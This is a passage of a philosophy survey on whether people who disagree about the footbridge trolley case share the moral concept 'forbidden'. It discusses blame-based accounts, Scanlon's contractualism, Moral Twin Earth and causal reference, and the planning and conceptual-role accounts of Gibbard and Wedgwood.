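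Mill therefore has room for acts beyond duty, even though he was a utilitarian. According to *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, he was trying to accommodate common-sense ideas about partiality and imperfection, so he separated immorality from "simple inexpediency", which often involves only failing to help people who have no acknowledged claim to our help. So a consequentialist doesn't have to be as strict as Ana. If Mill is right about the concept, her strictness also commits her to saying that everyone who does less than the best deserves at least some reproach.

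Mill's account leaves no room for excuses. Gibbard began with a similar proposal in his 1990 book *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings*: an act is wrong if and only if it is rational for the person who did it to feel guilty and for others to resent him. But he noticed that a person overcome by grief might lash out at a friend offering condolences, which may be wrong even though the grief excuses it. Darwall, in *A Gibbardian Account of (Narrow) Moral Concepts* (2022), accepts the correction and says that a wrong act is of a kind that would be blameworthy if done without an excuse. If Ana pushed the stranger in a blind panic, Ben could think she had done something forbidden and still not blame her.

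Darwall says that an excuse tends to defeat blame but not wrongness, while a justification counts against the act's being wrong at all. If we tell excuses from justifications this way, we need the concept *wrong* to understand a definition of "wrong" that mentions excuses. We might instead list the excuses, such as panic, ignorance and overwhelming grief, which all concern the agent's state of mind. But the list would have to include everything that excuses and nothing that justifies, and it is not obvious that someone without the concept *wrong* could draw it up.

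Nye (2022), in *Morality and the Bearing of Apt Feelings on Wise Choices*, avoids the problem by starting from a feeling that people have before they act. Someone who sees a person in trouble may feel that they "just can't" walk away. Nye calls this a feeling of obligation and describes it as an aversion tinged with guilt. On his account, to judge an act wrong is to judge that it is, on balance, fitting for the agent to feel obligated not to do it. The grieving person should have felt this before lashing out, even if guilt and anger would not be fitting afterwards. The account also allows for acts beyond duty. The stranger on the footbridge might feel that he had to jump, and that feeling might be fitting, but it would not be unfitting for him to lack it. An act is required only when it would be unfitting for the agent not to feel obligated to do it.

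These accounts might be circular in two other places. One is the emotion. If feeling guilty involves believing that one has done wrong, we can't explain wrongness in terms of guilt. Nye replies with the case of someone who breaks a friend's lamp despite taking every care. He may feel guilty, yet be quite sure he did nothing wrong and not even be inclined to think he did. The example seems right, but it shows only that guilt doesn't always come with the belief. One could still suspect that people who had never had any idea of wrongdoing wouldn't feel anything recognisable as guilt.

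The accounts also use the word "fitting", "deserved" or "warranted", which is admittedly normative. Gibbard and Darwall want to explain every normative concept by combining one basic normative idea with various attitudes. The desirable is what there is reason to desire, the credible is what there is reason to believe, and the wrong is what there is reason to blame people for doing without an excuse. This explanation of requirement is not circular, because we can understand what it is for a belief or a fear to be fitting without knowing anything about duties. But people who started with no normative concepts would still need to acquire this basic one.

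Ana and Ben can both accept an account of this kind. Ben thinks it fitting to feel that one can't push the stranger, and Ana thinks it fitting to feel that one can't leave the five to die. Nye points out that people have coherently believed very different things to be wrong, including harming others, cloning, breaches of etiquette and saying certain swear words. It is hard to find anything these beliefs have in common except the feelings people take to be fitting.

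Ana needs to distinguish fitting blame from useful blame. Suppose that blaming Ben for refusing to push would only make him miserable and less useful in the next emergency. If blame is fitting only when it increases welfare, then blaming Ben is not fitting, and on this account his refusal was not wrong, although Ana says it was. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Nye discusses, illustrates the difference. A reliable mind-reader will pay you now if you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow. The money is a reason to get yourself to form the intention, but it is no reason to drink the toxin. Similarly, the bad effects of blaming Ben are a reason not to blame him, but they don't affect whether he did something blameworthy. If Ana doesn't distinguish fitting blame from useful blame, it is doubtful that this account describes her concept.

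Darwall goes further than Gibbard's original proposal by asking what blame is. In his view, to blame someone is to demand that they take responsibility for what they did. The person blaming assumes that the demand is legitimate and that he has the authority to make it. So a moral requirement is something that people may hold one another accountable for doing. A hypocrite may still be in no position to voice blame, even when the person he criticises is blameworthy. Darwall's *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* also distinguishes obligations that we owe to a particular person from obligations for which we answer to the moral community as a whole. If Ben is right, Ana would have to answer for pushing the stranger both to him, if he survived, and to everyone else.

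Darwall uses this account of blame to explain why moral requirements seem to have more authority than rules of etiquette. Philippa Foot observed that a rule of etiquette, such as answering a third-person invitation in the third person, applies even to people who don't care about etiquette, though they might have no real reason to follow it. She thought the same could be true of morality. Darwall replies that we can't coherently blame someone while accepting that they had sufficient reason to do what they did. If wrong acts are those that warrant blame unless the person has an excuse, then there is never sufficient reason to do wrong.

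This reply builds a lot into the concept. A woman whose son is one of the five on the track might push the stranger and say afterwards that it was wrong, that she accepts the blame, and that she had sufficient reason to do it. On Darwall's view her attitudes conflict, because she must think either that her son's life justified the push, in which case it wasn't wrong, or that it didn't, in which case she lacked sufficient reason. Many people would have no trouble understanding her, though Darwall could answer that people can understand someone whose attitudes conflict.

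### Where Scanlon's question differs

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is the best-known attempt to explain wrongness through agreement. According to his formula, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. The formula does not refer to blame, so it allows for blameless wrongdoing. It also leaves room for acts that go beyond duty, since someone could presumably reject a principle that required him to die for people he has never met.

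*What we owe to each other by T. M. Scanlon*, a review of his book, points out that Scanlon recognised the formula might seem empty, because every plausible moral theory aspires to be justifiable to others. A utilitarian would presumably think hers is. So Ana and Ben might both accept the formula and disagree about which principles people could reasonably reject. But even if they accept it, it may not be part of what they mean by "required". Ana can suppose that someone could reasonably reject every principle requiring the push, and still think the push is required because it would save four more lives than it took. She may be wrong, but she is not misusing the word.

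This matters less if Scanlon is describing the property of wrongness rather than the concept. Adams (2001) takes the central topic of Scanlon's book to be the nature of right and wrong, so far as it concerns what we owe to each other. If an act is wrong because Scanlon's principles rule it out, in the sense that this is what being wrong consists in, Ana doesn't need to recognise this to have the concept. Mill, by contrast, asks what we mean to imply when we call an act wrong, and Gibbard asks what someone is judging when they judge it wrong. Darwall says in *From the Second Person*, an interview with 3:AM, that his claims are in the first instance about concepts. Raz's protected reasons belong with Scanlon's principles, because they are meant to show what sort of reason an obligation is. One can therefore combine Darwall's account of the concept with Scanlon's account of the property.

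An account of the property can also be circular. Nagel warns that Scanlon's method must not secretly rely on the moral principles it is supposed to justify. Suppose the stranger rejects a principle that allows people to push him. If his rejection is reasonable because pushing him would be wrong, the formula doesn't explain why pushing him is wrong. If it is reasonable because he would lose his life, then each of the five has an equally strong complaint against a principle that forbids the push. Ben might say that the stranger's complaint is special because others would be using him. But if that is enough to make it reasonable to reject the principle, it may also be enough to make the push wrong, and then it is unclear what the appeal to agreement adds.

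### A verdict without a judge

Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, argued that we no longer have a real concept of moral requirement or prohibition to explain. She accepted ordinary uses of "ought", as when we say that a machine ought to be oiled because it runs badly without oil. But "ought" also has a special moral sense, which suggests an absolute verdict on an action, like "guilty" or "not guilty". Anscombe thought that this sense came from the belief, held by Stoics, Jews and Christians, that God had laid down a law. Most philosophers kept using the word in this sense after they gave up the belief. She compared them to people who still use the word "criminal" after criminal law and criminal courts have been abolished and forgotten. The word would keep its emotional force but no longer express a real concept. She advised philosophers to drop the moral "ought" and ask instead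 whether acts are unjust or dishonest, as Aristotle did.

Darwall's history gives Anscombe some support, since Suárez, to whom he traces the distinction between law and counsel, was a Jesuit theologian. Mill also thought that the idea of justice began with conformity to law. But he described how it had spread to cases that no court deals with, where punishment comes from other people's opinion or a person's own conscience. This suggests a reply to Anscombe. In her story of the word "criminal", the courts have gone and nothing has replaced them. But people who stopped believing in a divine lawgiver still blamed one another, made excuses, felt guilty and demanded apologies. As long as people do these things, "forbidden" has a use, and if Ana is an atheist and Ben is religious, she can still deny exactly what he asserts.

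Anscombe could answer that blame needs authority as well as a practice. She ridiculed Kant's idea that people legislate for themselves, comparing it to calling each of one's own decisions a majority vote of one to nil, and argued that a legislator needs superior power. A community has power over its members, but Darwall distinguishes the authority to make a demand from power, which a gunman also has over his victim. Darwall would have to show that people have this authority over one another, and nobody can show that by analysing a concept. If nobody had it, nothing would be morally forbidden in his sense. The word "forbidden" would still have a meaning, as "witch" does, and Ana and Ben would have been making the same mistake about the same thing.

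## Sharing a concept by referring to the same property

If some acts really are forbidden, Ana's and Ben's words may refer to the same property, which is simpler than sharing a definition. Reference is the relation between a word or concept and what it picks out (its referent). People can refer to the same thing while holding incompatible theories about it, as they did with water for thousands of years.

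### Water, and Boyd's extension to morality

Before modern chemistry, many people believed that water was an element, but they were still talking about H2O. According to causal theories of reference, they could do so without a true description of H2O because their contact with it in rivers and cups shaped how they used the word "water".

The philosopher Hilary Putnam supported this kind of theory in 1975 by imagining Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, which looks and tastes like H2O but has a different chemical structure. People there also use the word "water" for clear, drinkable liquids. The usual intuition is that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O. Väyrynen points out in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that a causal theory explains this well, because a different substance regulates each community's use of the word. If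 a Twin Earthling said "that's water" about a glass of XYZ and one of us said "no, it isn't", we could both be right.

In 1988 Richard Boyd proposed that moral words refer in a similar way. Boyd is a moral naturalist, someone who thinks moral properties are natural properties, open to ordinary empirical study. On his theory, a word refers to a property roughly when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. In the simpler version given by Hambly (2024) in *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument*, people's beliefs get truer of the property because they interact with it. Boyd suggested that "good" might refer to a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life.

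The history of slavery shows how this might work. People once disagreed about slavery, but after seeing what it did to its victims and arguing about it, they mostly came to agree that it was wrong. Boyd attributes the earlier disagreement to self-interest and other biases. If he is right, both sides were talking about the same property, and one side was mistaken about it.

On this theory, Ana and Ben easily share a subject. They learned "forbidden" from the same community, so the same property presumably regulates their use of it. They have rival theories of this property, and at most one is right, but Ana's theory doesn't give her word a private meaning. Boyd says that Newtonians, similarly, were talking about mass and energy even though they were badly wrong about space and time. The theory also suggests an answer to the open question argument, since people could sensibly doubt that water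 was H2O even though it is.

### Two planets with one moral vocabulary

In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons replied to Boyd with a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth. The people on this planet speak a language that sounds just like English. They use "right" and "wrong" to evaluate acts and institutions, and to reason about people's well-being. They normally do what they judge to be right, and they treat rightness as especially important when deciding what to do. In later versions, they also feel guilty about doing what they call "wrong". A visitor from Earth would not hesitate to translate their "right" and "wrong" as moral words.

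Suppose a different property regulates the words on each planet. On Earth it is a consequentialist property, such as maximising happiness. On Moral Twin Earth it is a deontological one, such as conforming to a principle that the agent could will as a universal law. Everyone on Earth is rather like Ana, and everyone on Moral Twin Earth is rather like Ben.

Boyd's theory then seems to imply that the two peoples refer to different properties. If an Earthling says that pushing the stranger is right and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't, each may be telling the truth about a different property, like the two speakers with the glass of XYZ. But Horgan and Timmons think it is clear that the two speakers disagree and that one is denying exactly what the other asserts. If so, "right" doesn't get its referent the way "water" does.

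Ana and Ben are neighbours, so the causal theory doesn't imply that they are talking past each other. But the thought experiment still bears on their case. "Right" and "wrong" play the same role in people's decisions and feelings on both planets, though the planets have no regulating property in common. If this shared role is enough for a real disagreement between the planets, it may also be enough for one between Ana and Ben, without the causal connection. According to Hambly, many philosophers take the argument to show that the content of a moral concept depends at least partly on its practical role. Some go further and hold that any two concepts with this role must refer to the same property.

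### If the planets go on reasoning

Boyd's theory requires causal contact with a property, and the contact must put people in a position to learn about it. Väyrynen argues that Horgan and Timmons overlook this second requirement. He suggests that if people on both planets kept reasoning about morality without being misled by bias, they might converge on one planet's view or on some third view. In that case Boyd can say that their words referred to the same property all along and that they merely started with competing theories of it, which fits the intuition that they disagree.

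If the people of the two planets never come to agree about what is good, at most one group is getting closer to the truth, and the other group's failure needs an explanation. Perhaps that group doesn't use "good" for the same purposes, or began with too many false beliefs, or reasons in unreliable ways. Väyrynen thinks any of these explanations would make it unclear whether the two groups' words still refer to the same property. Methods that are useless for learning about goodness may be reliable for learning about something else, which may be what that group is talking about.

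His answer works well if the planets converge. If they don't, it works only if we would stop thinking that they disagree, and it isn't obvious that we would. Suppose Ana and Ben reasoned carefully for a thousand years and ended up with the views they hold now. Most people would probably say that they still disagreed about the push. A blog post, *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), argues that there are many internally coherent moral views, and that careful reflection can lead people to different ones depending on where they start. A naturalist could reply that only one of these views is correct, but the two planets are equal in every non-moral respect that seems relevant, so it is hard to see which natural fact would favour one view.

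### How much the intuition proves

Janice Dowell doubts that our intuitions about Moral Twin Earth tell us much about meaning. As Hambly explains her view, being competent with a word like "wrong" means being able to use it to communicate, coordinate with others and gather information. It doesn't require knowing what would make a word in a hypothetical foreign language mean the same. English speakers may therefore be no better at judging whether a Twin Earthling's "wrong" means *wrong* than at answering any other technical question about language.

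*Moral Twin Earth* (Geirsson 2003) gives further reasons for distrust. Putnam's example changes only the molecular structure of water, whereas Horgan and Timmons change many moral properties at once. We also care too much about morality to consider their example with detachment. And their example confuses the question of whether the words refer to the same property with the question of whether the speakers disagree. Geirsson has the intuition that the words refer to different properties, but also that the speakers can still disagree.

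Mark van Roojen has replied that translators regularly decide what foreign words mean without relying on competence in Dowell's sense. This seems fair, since a traveller who hears people use an unfamiliar word in apologies, reproaches and advice has some reason to translate it as "wrong", even without a theory of translation. But Geirsson's point about the two questions is harder to answer. If people's intuition is mainly that the speakers disagree, Horgan and Timmons need a further argument to show that the words have the same referent.

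Geirsson raises a problem for Boyd by imagining explorers who find reptiles that look just like tigers. The reptiles would have the properties that regulate our use of "tiger", such as the stripes and the shape, so he thinks Boyd would have to count them as tigers. The condition that Väyrynen emphasises may help Boyd here. Zoologists would soon notice the difference, and as they learned more, what people said about tigers would become truer of the mammals but not of the reptiles.

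### Properties that are easier to refer to

Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson accept that people on the two planets are talking about the same thing, and explain this by reference magnetism, the idea that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real divisions in the world. Philosophers call these properties "natural" or "elite". Hambly describes the simple model that Dunaway and McPherson use to illustrate the idea. Each possible referent gets one score for how well it fits what speakers say and another for how elite it is, and the word refers to whichever property has the highest total. If a single highly elite property is close to how people on both planets use "ought", both words may refer to it, even if it fits neither use perfectly.

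This account depends on what makes a property elite. David Lewis thought that the most elite properties were those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and that the longer another property's definition in terms of these, the less elite it was. But in the language of physics, the definitions of "maximises happiness" and any rival property might all be infinitely long. Laura and François Schroeter also find it incredible that the referent of "what one ought to do" should depend on how many logical connectives such a definition contains.

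Dunaway and McPherson therefore treat how elite a property is as basic, and say that we can recognise elite properties because respectable disciplines, possibly including ethics, use them. Michael Rubin, whose objection Hambly reports, asks what moral properties are supposed to explain. Some naturalists say that injustice causes social unrest. But grossly unequal societies tend to be unjust by both Kantian and rule-utilitarian standards, so either kind of injustice could explain the unrest equally well. If the elite property is instead the one that explains why acts are required, the best ethical theory determines what "required" refers to, and causal contact does little to determine it.

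Suppose everyone applies a word only to things they think have a certain property, and listeners always understand it that way. Hambly's more general worry is that if the word actually refers to a more elite property nearby, people can use it successfully all their lives to tell one another about something it doesn't refer to. Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the stability of "wrong" differently, deriving it from assumptions about ethics itself and a theory on which thoughts get their content from the best interpretation of the thinker.

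### Disagreeing when the words differ

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow grant Horgan and Timmons nearly everything but deny that the two peoples are merely talking past each other. They defend analytic naturalism, on which a community's moral words get their meaning from its "folk moral theory", roughly the principles that best explain its members' moral thought and behavior. "Obligatory" refers to whatever property best fits the word's role in that theory. If the theories on two planets differ enough, the words will refer to different properties.

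Their examples show that people can disagree even when they misunderstand each other's words. Sonya says that nobody may torture conscious beings for fun, and Kano, a visitor from another world, says that it is fine. In his language, "conscious" means "able to speak". They have misunderstood each other, but Kano still thinks it is fine to torture conscious beings who can speak, and Sonya doesn't. People can also disagree by saying something compatible with what they dispute. Kano knows that a match will start when it next rains, sees clouds to the east, and says that the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both statements could be true, but she is plainly disagreeing with him.

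Elliott and Isserow then imagine Sonya saying that giving to charity is "obligatory" and Kano saying that it is not. Suppose the word refers to different properties in their languages and both statements are true. Sonya will also believe that there are weighty reasons to give to charity, apart from any benefit to the giver. Kano will deny this, because he connects "obligatory" with weighty reasons just as she does. So they disagree about the reasons even if "obligatory" refers to different properties in their languages.

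This explanation assumes that the two planets share another normative concept, that of a reason. But different properties might regulate talk of reasons on each planet too. Elliott and Isserow reply that if two normative theories have similar links to the non-normative world (to feelings, motives and behaviour) but apply to different acts, they will probably make inconsistent demands on that world. This reply is less convincing in the footbridge case. Ana and Ben already agree about the trolley and the deaths, and we could suppose that they also agree about how people feel and behave. It is hard to see what non-normative fact they would still disagree about.

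If Elliott and Isserow are right that people can disagree without referring to the same property, Moral Twin Earth is weaker evidence against naturalism. But then Ana and Ben's disagreement on the footbridge is also weaker evidence that they refer to the same property.

### The same problem for one person

Some philosophers have tried to do without disagreement altogether. Sinhababu's *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* describes an astronaut who wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash. A nurse says that the astronaut comes from one of two nearly identical planets, though nobody knows which yet, and that the crash may have damaged the astronaut's moral judgement. She describes the footbridge case and asks about pushing, and the astronaut answers that it is wrong. The nurse records this answer and then explains how the planets differ. On one, treating people as ends in themselves regulates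 moral concepts, and everyone agrees that pushing is wrong. On the other, total happiness regulates them, and everyone agrees that one should push. Soon the nurse returns and says that the astronaut is from the planet where happiness regulates moral concepts.

If the causal theory were true, this news should settle the matter, and the astronaut should conclude that pushing is right. Sinhababu thinks it settles nothing. By contrast, someone who learned that XYZ regulated the word "water" at home, and that a head injury had confused their beliefs about chemistry, would accept that water is XYZ. Readers with utilitarian sympathies may find the astronaut's case less clear, so Sinhababu offers a variant in which people on the astronaut's home planet apply "right" to killing strangers.

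The case also avoids Dowell's objection. She contrasted Putnam's example, which is about what is water, with Moral Twin Earth, which is about whether speakers of different languages disagree. The astronaut only has to decide whether pushing is wrong. A causal theorist could say that the astronaut should accept that pushing is morally right and not care much about morality. Sinhababu replies that facts about causal regulation are no reason to give up a moral belief.

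In his other case, concern for everyone's happiness and respect for persons turn out to have been a brief episode, and racial, class and gender hierarchies regulate moral concepts most strongly over the whole of history. The causal theory then implies that racism is right. Boyd could answer that bias has distorted how people use "right", since his theory allows for distorting influences. But he would need a way to tell a distorting influence from a regulating one. If the hierarchies regulate "right", then beliefs become more accurate about its referent as they move towards racism, and the egalitarians look biased.

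Hambly's one-person case concerns reasoning. It adapts an example in which Peter unknowingly moves between Earth and Putnam's Twin Earth. On some theories, he ends up with two concepts that he expresses with the word "water". If he remembers a lake on Earth, looks at one on Twin Earth, and concludes that both contain water, he commits a fallacy by changing the subject halfway through. In Hambly's version, Simon moves to a planet where a different property regulates "ought". He judges that James, who lives there, has done what he ought to do. He remembers John doing what he ought to do on Earth, and concludes that each has done what he ought to do at least once. Hambly finds it very plausible that Simon has made no mistake, but a causal theory implies that he has made the same one as Peter.

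Simon would presumably notice that people on the new planet apply "ought" differently. Hambly replies that on Earth we don't usually take such differences to show that others have a different concept. He also explains why "ought" should differ from "water". If "ought" referred to whatever property people were in contact with when they introduced the word, our ancestors couldn't initially have been wrong about what they ought to do. This is less of a problem for Boyd than for Putnam, because Boyd makes reference depend on what people learn later. A causal theorist can also insist that Simon has made a mistake without noticing it. The astronaut's case is more persuasive, because readers can answer the nurse's question without any view about when two thoughts contain the same concept.

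*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), a response to a 2025 book by Timothy Williamson, describes a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who has no false beliefs. She might know everything that is right in our sense and everything that is right in the inhabitants' sense, but she would still have to decide which sense to act on.

### Which property could everyone be talking about?

In *A Common Subject for Ethics*, Schroeder (2019) says that Moral Twin Earth has distracted philosophers from a different problem. Horgan and Timmons ask how we could all refer to a certain property, and assume that it doesn't matter which property. To rule out every naturalistic answer, they would need a counterexample to every naturalistic theory of reference, including theories nobody has thought of yet. They could be confident of finding these counterexamples only if they knew what our intuitions about meaning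 depend on. If these intuitions depend on how words motivate people, naturalists can include motivation in their theories, since it is a natural phenomenon. Schroeder compares Horgan and Timmons to someone who attacks naturalistic theories of doughnuts with examples about holes, but doesn't let the theories mention holes.

The other problem, which he calls the Common Subject Problem, is to identify a property that everyone who talks about right and wrong could be talking about. Suppose that being wrong is the same property as failing to maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. It is easy to see how Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, could have been talking about that property, since he thought about pleasures and pains whenever he had a moral question to answer. It is much harder to see how Kant could have been, or Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote influential papers on abortion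 and self-defence and often set consequences aside entirely.

Thomson could have false beliefs about wrongness and still be able to identify it, just as people who thought water was an element could still find water, because their way of recognising it didn't depend on their theory. They sometimes failed to recognise snow as water, or drank clear spirits by mistake, but these were understandable errors. If wrongness is failing to maximise pleasure, however, Thomson's whole way of finding out what is wrong is unreliable. Yet she clearly has a lot of moral knowledge. She knows that people generally shouldn't kill the innocent or break their promises, and she can't have learned everything she knows from others. The problem is to find a property that Bentham, Kant and Thomson could all know about, given how differently they think. Ben raises a similar difficulty for Ana, because he knows without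 adding up welfare that it is wrong to torture a stranger for amusement.

Schroeder divides the responses into three groups. Dividers conclude that there is no single property that everyone is talking about, or that moral talk has a common subject only in some looser sense. They include relativists and expressivists, who hold that moral judgements express attitudes or plans and do not primarily describe facts. Deflaters think the problem is easy to answer or isn't real. Uniters, whom Schroeder wants readers to take more seriously, think the problem is real and gives us a reason to prefer some accounts of wrongness to others. A good account should explain how people with very different moral views could all know some moral truths.

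A Deflater might say that Thomson knows less than we suppose, or that she learned the general truths from her elders, though nobody could have inherited a verdict on the second Gulf War. Schroeder finds it more promising to say that people form moral beliefs in several ways. Thomson might have some knowledge because one of her methods, perhaps sympathy, is a good guide to pleasure and pain, even though the others mislead her. If wrongness were instead a Kantian property, we would need the psychological hypothesis that Bentham had some sense of whether people could universalise the principles they act on. Some of these hypotheses may be true and others false. This supports the Uniters, because it means some properties are better candidates than others.

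One of the Uniters' candidates is the ideal observer theory, which identifies wrong acts with those that a perfectly informed, rational and impartial observer would disapprove of. A small mistake about what such an observer would think can lead to a large mistake about which acts are wrong, so Ana and Ben could both follow the observer's attitudes fairly well and still disagree about the push. They don't need to believe the theory or have heard of it, as long as each tries to be informed and impartial when thinking about what is wrong. Schroeder mentions other candidates, including the view that the balance of reasons determines what is right and wrong. Darwall's objection to a similar view was about the concept of requirement, so a Uniter can still accept this view as a claim about the property.

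The ideal observer theory unites Ana and Ben only if there is something that every ideal observer would disapprove of. But informed, rational and impartial observers might hold different coherent moral views, as the blog post on Moral Twin Earth suggests. If one approved of the push and another condemned it, the Uniter would have to say which observer counts.

Schroeder also rejects the idea, familiar from Rawls, that people need a common concept to have a common subject. Two people who want to be sure that their disagreement is real should look for a fixed point, something they both accept about the matter in dispute. Different pairs can rely on different fixed points. Ana and Ben might rely on their agreement that torturing strangers is wrong. If Ana then meets someone who thinks that such torture is permitted but that breaking a promise is wrong, the two of them can rely on their agreement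 about promises. There may be nothing about right and wrong that all three accept.

Schroeder also doesn't think that a common concept would be enough. Ralph Wedgwood has an account of the concept *ought* that people with any moral views could share, but we would still have to ask which property the concept refers to. Schroeder thinks fixed points help people check that they are talking about the same thing, but they are talking about the same thing because they refer to the same property. Otherwise, a series of conversations, each with a new fixed point, could lead from morality to etiquette and then to the rules of chess.

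## Sharing a concept by using it the same way in decision and blame

In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined a missionary who lands on an island of cannibals with a grammar book. By coincidence, the islanders' word for "good" is also "good". The missionary applies it to people who are meek and gentle, while the islanders apply it to people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. His choices puzzle them, but they understand that he is commending the people he calls good, because they use the word to commend people too.

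Suppose instead that "good" meant "meek and gentle" to the missionary and "rich in scalps" to the islanders. If the islanders denied that a meek man was good, they would only be saying that he had few scalps, and the missionary could agree. Merli (2002) sets out Hare's reasoning in *Return to Moral Twin Earth*. People really disagree only if they mean the same thing by the words in dispute. If the meaning of "good" were primarily descriptive, groups with sufficiently different standards couldn't really disagree about what is good. But they can, so the primary meaning of "good" must be evaluative.

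The same could be true of "forbidden". Ana and Ben apply it to opposite acts on the footbridge, but both use it to rule out acts when deciding what to do, to warn others against those acts, and to blame people who do them anyway.

But people can use a word with the same meaning to do different things, so its meaning can't simply be what they do by saying it. In Merli's example, someone who says "it would be financially crazy to take this trip" may be urging us to stay at home or encouraging us to go anyway. A teenager may recommend a film by saying that the school has forbidden it. Many philosophers therefore look at a concept's conceptual role, which is the part it plays in a thinker's inferences, decisions and feelings.

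### Judgements as plans

Gibbard's version of this idea is that to think one ought to do something is, roughly, to plan to do it. *Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) gives an example about belief. We ought to believe in natural selection, given our evidence, but Hume ought not to have believed in it, given his. To think this is to plan to believe in natural selection if one has our evidence, but not if one has Hume's. People can make such plans for situations they will never be in, including being someone else.

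When Ana thinks Ben ought to push the stranger, she is therefore planning to push the stranger if she is ever in Ben's place, with all of Ben's characteristics. Ben plans not to push in that situation. Nobody could carry out both plans, yet Ana and Ben describe the trolley, the deaths and the stranger's wishes the same way.

Two people can have different plans without disagreeing. If Ana plans to order tea and Ben plans to order coffee, each plan is about the planner's own drink, and Ana probably doesn't plan to drink tea in the case where she has Ben's tastes. In the footbridge case, however, they have incompatible plans for the same person in the same situation. Their disagreement resembles a change of mind. If Ana planned yesterday to push and plans today not to, she has rejected yesterday's plan, even if she has learned no new facts. The comparison is not conclusive, because Ana needs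 her own plans to fit together over time, and it is less obvious why they should fit with Ben's. But she and Ben also have to decide together whom to stop and whom to blame, and they can't do that if each only notes what the other plans.

A plan to act can't explain every deontic judgement, because someone can think an act is permitted without planning to do it. Gibbard therefore says that normative beliefs are plans or, more generally, restrictions on plans. To think that an act is permitted is presumably to reject any plan that rules it out. Gibbard also explains the connection between "forbidden" and blame by defining wrongness in terms of guilt and anger. If Ben thinks that pushing is forbidden, he plans to feel guilty if he pushes without an excuse, and to resent Ana if she does.

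Gibbard's account includes a test for whether someone's moral word is really descriptive. Suppose an egoist claims that by "ought" he just means "would be most gratifying". Gibbard imagines that he is about to become this man, but plans not to torment chickens even when that would be most gratifying. He then asks whether he should accept the man's sentence "One ought to torment the chicken". If he plans to reject it, he is rejecting the man's account of what the word means. We can apply the test to Ana by supposing that she planned never to push anyone, even when pushing would produce the most welfare. If she should then stop saying that pushing is required, her use of "required" depends on her plans, and the link between requirement and welfare belongs only to her conception of requirement.

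The word "should" in this test matters because Gibbard thinks claims about meaning are normative. On his view, what a word means depends on which sentences the speaker ought to accept. His example is the word "mass". Newtonian physicists took mass to be constant, so for them it was equivalent to say that force equals mass times acceleration or that it equals the rate of change of momentum. In Einstein's theory, as Gibbard presents it, mass increases with velocity, so the two claims characterise different magnitudes. Quine thought there was no fact of the matter about which one the Newtonians meant. Gibbard thinks it depends on what they ought to have said if given Einstein's evidence, and people who agree on every fact about how the Newtonians used the word could still disagree about that.

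If Gibbard is right, someone could have a complete record of how Ana and Ben use "forbidden" and still have to make a normative judgement about whether they mean the same by it. He admits that his account is in a way circular, since he also treats his claim about the meaning of "ought" as a plan for using the word. The circularity need not make the account false, but we can't use the account to settle whether two people share a concept without using the concept *ought* ourselves.

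### Wedgwood's rule

Ralph Wedgwood also explains *ought* through its connection with decision, but he thinks that the concept refers to a real property. Sinclair (2017), in *Conceptual Role Semantics and the Reference of Moral Concepts*, focuses on Wedgwood's account of a closely related thought, that one act is, all things considered, a better thing for me to do at a certain time than another. Write B(x, y, me, t) for the thought that x is better than y in this sense. One basic rule makes it the thought it is:

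B(x, y, me, t) → a conditional intention to do x rather than y

The intention is conditional because it concerns what to do if one does either x or y. The arrow means that accepting the thought commits one to the intention, so that if accepting the thought is rational, so is having the intention, at least when the question of whether to have it comes up. To have the concept, a person must be disposed to follow this rule, and that disposition must not depend on an independent justification for following it. Sinclair says his points about this account apply equally to Wedgwood's account of *ought*.

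The word "and" illustrates how a rule could determine what a concept refers to. Someone who grasps "and" will infer "it is cold and it is raining" from "it is cold" and "it is raining", and will infer each of those from the longer sentence. For these inferences never to lead from truth to falsehood, the longer sentence must be true exactly when both shorter ones are. So the rules for using "and" determine what it contributes to the truth of a sentence.

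Wedgwood extends this idea to rules that lead from a belief to an intention, assuming that intentions, like beliefs, can be correct or incorrect. The concept refers to whatever relation makes its rule both valid and complete. The rule is valid if, whenever the belief is correct, the intention it leads to is correct and no alternative is. The rule is complete if the intention is correct only when the belief is. B therefore refers to the relation that holds between two acts exactly when it is correct to prefer the first and a mistake to prefer the second.

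On the footbridge, Ana accepts that pushing is better than not pushing and forms the intention to push. Ben accepts that not pushing is better and forms the intention not to push. Both follow the rule, so both have the concept, and they are disagreeing about the same relation. Suppose it is in fact correct to refrain. If B referred to the relation of producing more welfare, Ana's thought would be true but her intention would be a mistake, and the rule would be invalid. So B would have to refer to some other relation. If it is correct to push, because welfare is all that counts, B holds exactly when one act produces more welfare than another. The rule mentions neither welfare nor using people as mere means, and it doesn't determine which intentions are correct, which is what Ana and Ben are arguing about.

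This also explains how moral judgement differs from chess, which deontic logic couldn't explain. Accepting that the rules of chess require a move doesn't commit a player to making it. But Wedgwood's rule is about what one ought to do all things considered, and an act can be the best thing to do without being required. One could add a rule that accepting that an act is forbidden commits one to blaming anyone who does it without an excuse. By Wedgwood's method, "forbidden" would then refer to whatever property makes such blame correct.

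### Which conceptual roles matter

Sinclair classifies accounts of moral concepts by three features of the roles they mention. Wide roles include links to things outside the head, as when H2O causes thoughts about water, while narrow roles include only links between a person's own states of mind. An account may treat the links between states of mind as normative, so that one state rationally commits a person to another, or it may only describe which states tend to produce which. An account is purely doxastic if these links lead only to further beliefs, and conative if they also lead to desires, plans and intentions.

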